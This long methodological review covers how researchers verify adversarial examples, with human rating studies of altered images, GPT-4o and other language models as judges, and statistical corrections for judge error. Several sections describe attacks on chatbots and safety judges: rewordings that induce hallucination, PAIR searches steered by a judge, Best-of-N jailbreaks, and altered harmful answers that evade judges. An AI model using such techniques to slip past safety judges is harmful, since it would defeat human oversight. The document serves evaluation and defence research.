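The other 100 images were 50 unaltered photographs and 50 photographs altered by the same attack. In the first experiment, 74 of 128 people remained. Of the rest, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, five failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out, never started or had technical problems. Many who failed the colour test had never chosen the answer "I don't see a digit", so some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind.

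Screening matters especially in this kind of study because people who click at random give real and altered images the same average rating, which makes any attack look successful. But the participants who passed screening had just practised spotting edits and knew that some of the images would be altered. Like the participants in the phishing study who knew its purpose, they were probably more watchful than someone glancing at a photograph.

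### Showing that two averages are close enough

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two averages are equal. If the result is not significant, the averages may be nearly equal, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than the tolerance. The data have to rule this out in both directions, so it combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction.

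Suppose 200 people give real images an average rating of 0.90 and altered images 0.82. The difference d is 0.08. Suppose also that its standard error, the typical variation if researchers repeated the study with other people and images, is 0.05. The two test values are

(d + 0.2) / SE = 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6

(0.2 − d) / SE = 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4

In a large sample, each value must exceed about 1.645 to be significant at the 5% level. Both do, so the study shows that the difference lies within the tolerance. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, about 0.00 to 0.16, fits between −0.2 and 0.2.

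With 50 people, the standard error would be about twice as large, 0.10. If d is still 0.08, the test values fall to 2.8 and 1.2, and the second is too small to show equivalence. An ordinary test would not find a difference either, because d / SE is only 0.8 and would have to reach about 1.96.

An even smaller study would make the ordinary test more misleading. With 12 people, the standard error would be about 0.20, so the test would usually miss a difference of 0.3, which is well outside the tolerance. A small sample favoured the attack in this way in the study of rewritten source code, whereas it makes it harder for an attack to pass an equivalence test.

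A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting what it was designed to detect, if that is present. In this example, an attack whose images people rate exactly like real ones would have only about a 28% chance of passing with 50 participants. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 107 participants, or about 215 if the true difference were 0.08.

### None of the six attacks passed

The study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. It applied all six to the same 2,966 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Across the six experiments, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for altered images.

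| Attack | Method | Fooled the model | Altered images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours parts of the image | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours objects in typical colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
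| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even for AdvPP, the attack that people found most convincing, the difference was more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that people can easily distinguish the altered images from real ones, contrary to earlier papers' claims about such attacks.

Their argument from the equivalence test needs one more step. They point out that the test could not rule out, for any attack, that real images were rated more than 0.2 higher. This result alone would not prove that people noticed the changes, just as failing to find a difference does not prove equality. But the p-values all rounded to 1.000, so the reverse test, for a difference larger than 0.2, would be highly significant for all six attacks.

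NCF fooled the model most often but was also the easiest attack for people to notice, while AdvPP rarely fooled the model. Images from SemAdv, the simplest attack, looked more real than those from cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, so more complicated methods did not always produce more realistic images.

Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments rated real images lower than participants in the other experiments did. They also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19. Convincing fakes may have made them doubt real photographs too. Comparing AdvPP's images with the real images from the NCF experiment would have given a rating difference of 1.55 instead of 1.11. Each group of participants therefore needs its own unaltered images for comparison.

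The attacks might make less noticeable changes against an ordinary model. Fazlija and colleagues chose a model that its developers had trained to withstand small pixel changes, and they suggest that the attacks may have had to make more obvious changes to fool it.

### Fifty people can expose a bad attack

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier plan for the project, proposed recruiting 690 people for each of three attacks to find out how many participants a study needs. The first three experiments had only 61 to 74 participants each. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 from each experiment and found that the average rating of real images hardly varied between groups (standard deviation about 0.03). They concluded that 50 participants were enough.

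But the groups consisted largely of the same people, since any two groups of 50 drawn from 61 participants share at least 39. Correcting for this overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly twice the uncorrected figure.

The tolerance of 0.2 comes from the same calculation. In the SemAdv experiment, where the groups varied most, the average for real images ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings vary with the choice of participants, and does not measure how much suspicion an attacker can raise and still succeed.

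Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack with 50 participants. Its images' average rating was almost the same as AdvPP's (−0.52) and differed from that of real images by 1.01, but the attack fooled the model in only 3.6% of cases. The two published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21. No attack could have passed with that much uncertainty, because even a measured difference of zero would have had a 90% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.35.

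The standard error might be smaller for an attack whose images are indistinguishable from the originals, because participants could not differ in how well they spot them. Even so, 50 participants may be too few to show that a better attack is unnoticeable, although they were enough to show that these seven are noticeable.

### Automated scores against the same ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with automated measures of image quality. They ranked the six attacks on eight measures and combined the ranks into one score. NCF ranked first, although people found its images the least convincing. AdvPP and ACA ranked last.

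The number of images may explain part of this result. Several measures compare a whole set of altered images with the set of real ones, and at least one, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small sets. NCF supplied about 2,700 images, but AdvPP supplied only 241.

Scores for individual images avoid this problem, but they did not match people's ratings well either. The researchers tested 15, including LPIPS. TOPIQ did best overall. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and at most 0.27 for the other attacks, and it was slightly negative for cAdv. (A correlation of 1 would mean that TOPIQ and the ratings ranked the images in the same order.) Images from four of the attacks had only two or three ratings each on average, so chance may have hidden some agreement. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation for them was still only 0.10.

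### GPT-4o as a first screen

Finally, Fazlija and colleagues gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. It received much the same instructions as the participants and rated each image separately on the same scale. It rated 95.8% of the real images positively. The table shows how often it rated altered images negatively and how far their average rating fell below that of real images.

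| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Difference, GPT-4o | Difference, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |

GPT-4o consistently flagged four of the six attacks, but missed about 70% of AdvPP's images and 39% of ACA's. It rated AdvPP's images 0.50 on average, on the "real" side of the scale, while people tended to suspect them, rating them −0.52. A researcher who checked individual images with GPT-4o alone would accept most of AdvPP's. AdvPP and ACA also had the smallest differences in people's ratings, so GPT-4o was least reliable where the images were hardest to judge.

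It did much better at judging an attack as a whole. It rated real images at 1.81 on average and AdvPP's images at 0.50, so the difference was still far above 0.2. By this measure it would have rejected all six attacks, as people did, and it ranked the three least noticeable ones in the same order. It has to rate unaltered images as well, because AdvPP's average would look harmless without that comparison.

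None of the six attacks was imperceptible, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o would recognise one that was. GPT-4o might also reject images that people accept. For now, a strong signal from GPT-4o is a reason to improve an attack before recruiting participants, but the human study is still needed when the signal is weak.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at spotting the diffusion-based attacks. Fazlija and colleagues have published their images and ratings, so others can repeat the test, though a newer model may have been trained on them.

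## Language models as reviewers

People judge meaning more accurately than similarity scores measure it, but they are too slow to check every version an attack tries. A language model can compare two texts within seconds, so researchers increasingly use one as a judge. It will make mistakes, as GPT-4o has with altered photographs and other models have with pairs of programs, so careful researchers first compare a sample of its judgements with human labels.

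### A rubric, a pair of texts and a verdict

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, attacked chatbots that answer questions from a supplied document, such as a company's annual report. The attacker may change only the question. An attack succeeds if the original answer was faithful to the document, the new answer is not, and both questions mean the same. The researchers checked the last condition in four steps:

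1. They wrote a rubric. Each question must entail the other, the new one must not add irrelevant information or omit anything important, and both must have the same correct answer.
2. They gave the rubric and both questions to the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and told it to imagine being an expert in the field.
3. The judge returned "true" or "false" with a brief reason.
4. Two people applied the same rubric to 150 randomly chosen examples, and the researchers compared their labels with the judge's.

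The judge has to test entailment in both directions because it can hold in only one. For example, "the shop sells red shoes" entails "the shop sells shoes", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

Some attacks tried thousands of rewordings, too many for the judge to check, so they used a sentence encoder during the search and the judge only at the end. In a side experiment with a word-replacement attack, the judge rejected at least three quarters of the rewordings that had fooled the chatbot, even when the encoder's similarity threshold was 0.99. The published rates suggest that each setting had only 12 to 15 questions, but the result was similar in all 12 settings.

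Some rewordings that the judge accepted are doubtful. One attack changed "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The document lists kinds of competitor, such as banks and venture debt funds, and the chatbot replied that it could not answer. The study counts this as a success for the attack, but the new question adds a condition and could be asking for company names.

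The rubric also does not test plausibility. One attack leaves the question intact and adds up to three tokens at the end. In one case it added a stray "A", and the chatbot responded by inventing multiple-choice options. The question still means the same thing, but a reader would notice the extra letter.

### What a kappa of 0.68 means

Two reviewers who each accept half of all pairs at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

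κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Sharma and colleagues do not publish the counts behind their kappas, but their other figures for the first annotator fit this table, if "positive" in the paper means "equivalent":

| | Annotator: equivalent | Annotator: not equivalent |
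|---|---|---|
| Judge: equivalent | 66 | 15 |
| Judge: not equivalent | 9 | 60 |

They agreed on 126 of 150 pairs, so pₒ is 0.84. The judge accepted 54% of the pairs and the annotator 50%, so by chance both would accept 0.54 × 0.50 = 27% and both would reject 0.46 × 0.50 = 23%. That makes pₑ 0.50, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

Kappa was 0.639 between the judge and the second annotator, and 0.634 between the two annotators. With 150 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the first value runs from about 0.56 to 0.80, so the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

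This limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Suppose half the pairs are equivalent, and each annotator is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The annotators will agree on 82% of pairs, a kappa of 0.64. A perfect judge would agree with each annotator on only 90% of pairs, a kappa of 0.80, because it would disagree whenever that annotator was wrong. A judge about as accurate as the annotators should have a kappa of about 0.64 with each of them.

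But the annotators' and the model judge's errors may not be independent. If a rewording replaces one financial term with another that only an accountant would recognise as different, both annotators and the judge may accept it. Their agreement then raises kappa even though all three are wrong. Telling a model to imagine being an expert does not guarantee that it can distinguish the terms, and comparing its answers with those of people who can't will not reveal the error.

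Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors. In the table, the annotator rejected 15 of the 81 pairs that the judge accepted, so 19% of the judge's acceptances were false passes. (If "positive" means "not equivalent", the figure is 9 of 69, or 13%.)

Safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, can flag safe answers or miss harmful ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge and human annotators agreed on 454 of 500 answers, with a kappa of 0.811. In the other 46 cases, the judge flagged 43 answers that the annotators considered safe and missed only three that they considered unsafe. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful answers in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagged about ten. The paper's conclusion that the judge misses one violation in ten is based on dividing the 26 by all 270 answers, including the safe ones. Its other figures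 imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers.

### Comparing the model with one more person

No particular kappa settles whether a model may replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether it represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. For a yes-or-no label, the test works like this:

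1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person, here called Anna. For each item, they count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with Anna.
3. They calculate how often the model does at least as well as Anna (ρ_model) and how often Anna does at least as well as the model (ρ_Anna). Ties count for both.
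4. They test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_Anna − ε. The margin ε allows for the model's lower cost. If the test succeeds, the model wins against Anna.
5. They repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model and Anna tie on 80 of 100 items, the model does better on 8, and Anna does better on 12. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_Anna is 0.92. With ε = 0.15, the model wins (p ≈ 0.008), although Anna does better on more items. With ε = 0.10, it does not (p ≈ 0.09).

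Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The value is highest for experts because they cost the most to hire, so replacing them saves the most money. But this gives the model the most leeway in tasks that need experts, where errors may also do the most harm. The researchers accept other values if a study justifies them, for example by how harmful mistakes would be.

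On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape.

None of the ten datasets consisted of adversarial examples, for which some of the test's assumptions are less likely to hold. A random sample shows how the model performs on similar items, but a new attack may produce changes absent from the sample. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately. Researchers could follow the same principle by treating each attack as its own domain, and they would then have to repeat the test whenever an attack changed.

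The test also uses the annotators' collective opinion as its standard, so a poor model can pass if they are careless or lack the necessary knowledge. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the annotators, report how well they agree, and use a small ε if agreement is low. Sharma and colleagues had two annotators, below the recommended minimum of three.

The test can also pass a useless judge when one label is rare. Suppose three people accept the same 95 of 100 pairs as equivalent and reject the other five, while a judge accepts all 100. The judge ties with each person on 95 pairs and loses on five. With ε = 0.1, it passes against all three, although it would accept every invalid example and its kappa with each person would be 0. Something similar happened in a dataset of text summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A model that did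 the same passed on consistency, although its scores for the whole dataset correlated only weakly with theirs (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. Researchers who check attacks could also report false passes and false rejections separately.

### When judge errors change a conclusion

Researchers often use a judge's verdicts to compare two attacks, and small errors can reverse the result. Suppose 40% of the texts from each attack are valid, and the judge accepts all of these. It also accepts 10% of the invalid texts from the first attack and 30% of those from the second, which are more fluent. The judge would then accept 46% of the first attack's texts and 58% of the second's. With 1,000 texts per attack, this false difference is highly statistically significant, and adding more texts would make it look more certain.

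In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of error leads to wrong conclusions in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economic questions than another's. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. The errors were mostly missed effects rather than false positives.

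More accurate models were less likely to produce misleading results, but the risk did not depend on how closely human annotators agreed. Labelling by a model can therefore mislead even on tasks where people agree closely. Conclusions close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%.

Researchers can also manipulate results through their choice of model and prompt wording. By choosing among the 18 models and a few versions of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses for which there was no real effect. Someone testing an attack could try several judges and report only the most favourable result. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

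They also found that using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for methods that added many model labels without correcting for their errors. Statistical corrections could reduce false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. The study did not cover attacks, so these percentages may not apply to them, but a comparison of two attacks is open to the same error.

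### An attack that searches against its judge

The main objection to an automated judge is that it is also a model, and an attack that tries many versions of an example can find ones the judge gets wrong, even if the attack isn't designed to fool it.

For example, suppose an attack tries 200 rewordings of a question, and 190 of them change its meaning. Changing the question often changes the answer, so 95 of those 190 fool the chatbot, compared with only one of the 10 that preserve the meaning. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of changed questions will accept about five of the 95, along with the one valid rewording. About five of the six reported successes are then false passes, even though the judge is right about 95% of the changed questions.

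The same calculation casts doubt on the word-replacement attack in the side experiment. In the human check, the first annotator rejected 75 of the 150 pairs. The judge had accepted either 15 or 9 of those 75, depending on what "positive" means, which is a false-pass rate of 20% or 12%. At those rates, it would accept two or three of 15 rewordings even if all 15 had changed the meaning. It accepted between zero and three per setting, so all the accepted successes could be false passes. However, the judge may reject clumsy word replacements more reliably than other changes.

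The risk grows if the judge guides the search. Sharma and colleagues adapted PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the text, so that each version receives a reward

R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

where S_hall is higher the less faithful the chatbot's answer is, and S_eq is 1 if an equivalence judge accepts the rewording and 0 if it does not. The large penalty λ pushes the attack towards rewordings that the judge accepts, whether or not they preserve the meaning. In one of the published examples, the original question asks for the best description of a tumour disease in Tasmanian devils. The new version asks how to classify "an organism that spreads through physical contact".

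The human check does not show how much this matters, because the paper reports agreement on equivalence only for all attacks together. Reporting agreement separately for PAIR and for the attacks that did not use the judge during the search would show whether the judge made more mistakes on PAIR's rewordings.

### Safety judges on altered and attacked answers

Researchers have measured these errors more thoroughly for safety judges, which assess harm rather than equivalence. Their error rates do not apply directly to a judge of meaning, but they show how far a judge's accuracy can fall on data its developers did not test it on.

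Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the answers in three other styles, and a person's labels for the new versions matched the original ones almost perfectly. They also altered the answers to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place. The table shows the share of harmful answers each judge missed, with the worst result for each kind of change.

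| Judge | Original answers | New style | Deliberately altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard, the best judge on the original answers, missed all 50 harmful ones after the alteration. HarmBench was the most robust in this comparison, but in a further test it missed 94%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones. A judge that misses harmful answers counts successful attacks as failures, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

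*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found many errors in the opposite direction. The study ran five attacks on four chatbots and had people label 6,642 answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful answers, but its own counts show the reverse.)

The researchers then gave four other judges a sample of answers that the first judge had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, these judges did only slightly better than guessing. They might do better on ordinary answers, because the sample left out most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge with exactly the same errors as the first would flag every answer in the sample and be right half the time, so the result is better evidence of how often judges share errors than of their general accuracy.

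Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when a judge wrongly flags harmless answers as harmful. If it does so 1% of the time, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Against one chatbot, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. They also found no clear sign that people judged the answers to be more harmful as the attacks progressed.

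### Hidden judges, panels and audits

Researchers can keep one judge out of the search for adversarial examples and use it only for the final check. An attack then can't adapt to that judge's verdicts, but it may still exploit errors that the judge shares with the one used in the search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such shared errors are common. Three of its judges assessed 51% to 59% of the answers correctly overall, but only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on those answers would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

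Shared errors also weaken panels of judges. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if they err independently, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of harmful request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. People can still use disagreement within a panel to choose cases to review, but agreement is not enough to skip the human check.

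The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five have a 71% chance of including at least one that is. But if the judge misunderstands a particular request, all five may be wrongly flagged. The study also offers a smaller benchmark, limited to 41 kinds of request that the judges handled better. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, but leaves out harms that are harder to judge, which may matter most.

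A human audit of a random sample of the accepted cases works even if the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose an attack makes 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts 600 as successes. If people review 100 of the 600 and find 75 valid, the corrected success rate is 45% instead of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 50%. Researchers should audit each attack separately, because a judge may make more errors on one attack than on another. They could also have people review some rejected cases to estimate how many valid ones the judge missed.

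The annotators in *SARSteer* did not know which model had produced an answer, whether a defence was active or what the judge had decided. An audit of altered texts could take the same precaution, since reviewers who know that the judge has accepted a text may be inclined to agree. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If two of them agree only as well as Sharma and colleagues' annotators did, they will disagree on a fair number of pairs, which may need a third opinion or that of someone who knows the subject.

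## What each kind of check costs, and how to combine them

Having people audit a random sample works for any automated check, not just a language model. The number of objects to review and the kind of reviewer needed depend on the constraint and on how the automated check errs.

| Case | Constraint at issue | Automated check | Typical error | Who judges otherwise | Objects examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
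| Android apps | Semantic preservation | Compare both versions' calls on a phone | False pass if the original's harmful code never ran | Malware analysts | 50 pairs of apps per attack in *DroidBreaker* |
| Windows programs, PDFs | Semantic preservation | Compare sandbox records | False rejection because runs differ | Malware analysts | 500 original PDFs in Xu and colleagues' study |
| Tables, network traffic | Whether the row could exist | Apply written or mined rules | False pass if a rule is missing | Experts who write and prune rules | 1,500 customer records in Ben-Tov and colleagues' test of their rules |
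| Source code | Semantic preservation and plausibility | Run test inputs, calculate naturalness scores | False pass on untested inputs, scores that contradict programmers | Programmers | 1,098 rewritings in Le-Cong and colleagues' study |
| Text | Label or meaning, and plausibility | Calculate similarity scores | False pass if one word reverses the meaning | Lay readers | Over 3,000 texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey |
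| Phishing pages | Plausibility to victims | Limit the visual change | False pass for typos, false rejection for backgrounds | Possible victims | 60 altered pages in Yuan and colleagues' study |
| Images | Label preservation and plausibility | Calculate quality scores, ask GPT-4o | False pass for subtle edits | Screened lay raters | 34,600 ratings in Fazlija and colleagues' study |
| Questions to chatbots | Same meaning | Ask a language model with a rubric | False passes that the attack's search finds | Annotators, sometimes experts | 150 pairs in Sharma and colleagues' human check |

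### What machines handle well

Automated checks work best when a machine can observe what matters, such as a program's output, a call to the text-sending function or an instalment that doesn't match the loan. They fail mainly because they lack something, such as a test input or a rule, which researchers can add once they notice it's missing.

An altered sentence should be judged by how readers understand it, and a phishing page is plausible if visitors believe it. An automated check can only predict these reactions, even when it uses the original for comparison, as similarity scores for text do. Researchers have to ask people to find out how good the predictions are, and they may have to ask again when the attack or the audience changes.

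Many adversarial examples have to meet some requirements that a machine can verify and others that need human judgement, so it makes sense to split the work. For a phishing page, a script can submit a test password and confirm that it reaches the attacker's server. People then only have to judge whether the page looks genuine.

### What human review costs

Fazlija and colleagues based their payments for rating images on 18 minutes at £9 an hour, or £2.70 per person. At that rate, the 346 participants whose ratings they used would cost about £934 before fees. But they had to invite 599 people to get those 346, and they also paid people who failed the screening tests. They estimate that a study with 50 usable participants costs about £215 including these payments, or £4.30 per usable participant.

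More convincing attacks cost more to test. In the two experiments where participants took about 23 minutes, a payment of £2.70 works out at only about £7 an hour. Fazlija and colleagues suggest raising the payment to £3.00 to £3.30 for such studies. An equivalence test also needs more participants to show that a good attack goes unnoticed. The 107 to 215 participants in the earlier worked example would cost about £460 to £920 at £4.30 each.

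Text takes longer to judge. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid 200 readers £3 each, or £600 in total, and recruited another 178 people through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. Each reader saw nine altered texts, so the paid readers received about 33p per text. The image study paid about 5p per altered image, not counting the people it screened out. But the readers answered several questions about each text, while the image raters gave a single rating.

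Experts cost more per hour and may need longer for each object. Suppose, for illustration, that a malware analyst charges £50 an hour and takes 30 minutes to review a program. Reviewing 50 programs would then cost £1,250, so a study might hire analysts only for cases that a sandbox cannot settle.

Human review can also strain the reviewers in ways that pay does not measure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people had to read thousands of chatbot answers that a judge had flagged as harmful. Reviewing a sample instead of every answer reduces both this exposure and the cost.

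### What machine checks cost

Fazlija and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o could rate 2,966 altered images for about $4.90 at June 2025 prices, compared with about $293 for a human study. The human study produces 5,000 ratings, so GPT-4o was about 35 times cheaper per rating. But GPT-4o missed most of the images produced by the AdvPP attack, so its low price is of little use for attacks like that.

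Running programs takes time even if the software is free. *DroidBreaker* compared only 50 pairs of apps per attack because each comparison took four minutes, although a single phone could get through 360 pairs in a day, not counting installation and resets. Digregorio and colleagues ran each Windows program ten times in a sandbox, which can take up to 50 minutes in total. At that rate, 323 programs would take one sandbox about 11 days.

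Attacks that aim for valid objects are usually slower too. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* compared how long several attacks take per example. PGD, which changes a malware file's feature vector without producing a program, took 0.002 seconds. AIMED, which alters the file itself and tests it in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. The sandbox may account for only part of this gap, because MoEvA2, which never runs a program but uses a genetic search that tries many variants, as AIMED does, took 36 seconds.

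People also have to set these checks up. An attack such as MoEvA2 usually needs an expert to write the rules as formulas, and anyone who tests altered malware needs an isolated machine to avoid infecting their own system.

### Filtering everything and reviewing a sample

A staged design uses the automated check on every object and has people review a random sample of both the passes and the rejections. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 objects and the check passes 800 of them. From earlier tests, the researchers know that it accepts 95% of valid objects and rejects 60% of invalid ones. If v is the share of valid objects, s the share of valid objects that the check accepts and r the share of invalid objects that it rejects, the pass rate is

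p = s × v + (1 − r) × (1 − v)

The first term counts valid objects that pass and the second counts invalid ones. Solving for v gives

v = (p + r − 1) / (s + r − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) ≈ 73%

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges. For the 1,000 objects, it gives this table:

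| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Invalid | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 86% of the passes (691 of 800) are valid. In medicine, this share is the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease.

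The correction fails if s + r = 1, because the denominator is then zero. A check that accepts 70% of valid objects and 70% of invalid ones will pass about 70% of any sample, so its pass rate contains no information about validity.

The human sample provides a more direct estimate. Suppose people review 160 of the passes and find 138 valid (86.25%), then review 40 of the rejections and find seven valid (17.5%). Weighting these shares by the size of each group gives

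0.80 × 0.8625 + 0.20 × 0.175 = 72.5%

This calculation does not need s or r.

The direct estimate is also more precise in this example. Its 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points, compared with ±6 if people had reviewed 200 objects chosen at random without using the filter. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var(v) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + v² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + r − 1)²

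where n is the number of objects the machine checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid objects that people labelled to measure r and s. With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled objects of each kind, the margin is about ±9 points. Even an unlimited number of machine checks would reduce it only to about ±7, because s and r would still be uncertain. The correction is more precise than human review alone only for some combinations of error rates and valid share, as Lee and colleagues point out.

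### When error rates carry over to another attack

The correction is useful when researchers want to reuse error rates they have already measured. If only 20% of a second attack's objects are valid, the same check will pass 51% of all the objects, and the correction will still recover the 20%. The 86% figure does not carry over, because only 37% of the second attack's passes would be valid.

But s and r have to be the same for both attacks. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing error rates across models can severely bias the corrected result, especially if the check is weak. If 73% of another attack's objects are valid, but the check rejects 50% of the invalid ones instead of the expected 60%, the estimate will be about five points too high. With a weaker check that accepts 80% of valid objects and rejects 30% of invalid ones instead of the expected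 40%, the estimate would be about 14 points too high.

The risk is greatest with attacks that search for examples that pass the check. Researchers can test whether the rates hold across groups. Sharma and colleagues did this for their Gemini judge, which might have been biased when judging whether a Gemini model's answers were faithful. They found no sign of a large difference: the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.83 and 0.89 for the Gemini model's answers, and 0.81 with both for a GPT model's.

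### How many objects people have to review

To estimate a valid share of about 70% to within ±5 points with 95% confidence, researchers need a random sample of about

1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 323 objects

Halving the margin to ±2.5 points takes four times as many, about 1,291. With only 50 objects, the margin is about ±13 points.

If three readers judge each of 323 altered texts at 33p per judgement, the review costs about £323. Comparing 323 pairs of Android apps would take one phone about 21.5 hours. In the staged example, reviewing 200 objects was enough for a margin of about ±5 points. Reviewing 200 texts at the same rate would cost £200.

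These margins do not account for reviewers' mistakes, because Lee and colleagues treat human labels as correct and assume that reviewers have already settled any disagreements. Some questions will produce more disagreements to settle than others. Sharma and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was unfaithful to its document (a kappa of 0.79), but less well on whether two questions meant the same thing (0.63).

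### Success and validity in the same object

*DroidBreaker* multiplies the success rate by the share of valid objects, which is correct only if success and validity are independent. The maximum error depends on the two rates.

AdvDroidZero fooled the Drebin detector with 84% of its apps, and 56% of the apps in the functionality test worked. Out of 100 apps, 84 would fool the detector and 56 would work, so between 40 and 56 would do both. Scano and colleagues' estimate of 48% is in the middle of this range. For DroidBreaker, the corresponding rates are 94% and 92%, which narrows the range to between 86% and 92%, so the assumption about how many apps do both matters much less.

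The range is wide when few apps fool the detector. Against a detector called APIGraph, AdvDroidZero succeeded with 30% of newer apps. Multiplication gives 17%, but the true figure could be from 0% to 30%, even before allowing for the small sample.

Scano and colleagues also use the same 56% whether AdvDroidZero made 10 queries or 40. Their adjusted success rate against Drebin rises from 37% at 10 queries to 48% at 40. If the extra queries led to more changes that broke apps, the real gain would be smaller. Sampling only apps that fooled the detector, separately for each number of queries, would avoid both assumptions.

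### Training on objects that could not exist

Sometimes validity doesn't need to be checked, for instance when a thorough search of the feature space has already ruled out any successful attack. Invalid examples might also help in adversarial hardening (training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels). If so, a defender could generate training data quickly and avoid the cost of sandboxes and reviewers.

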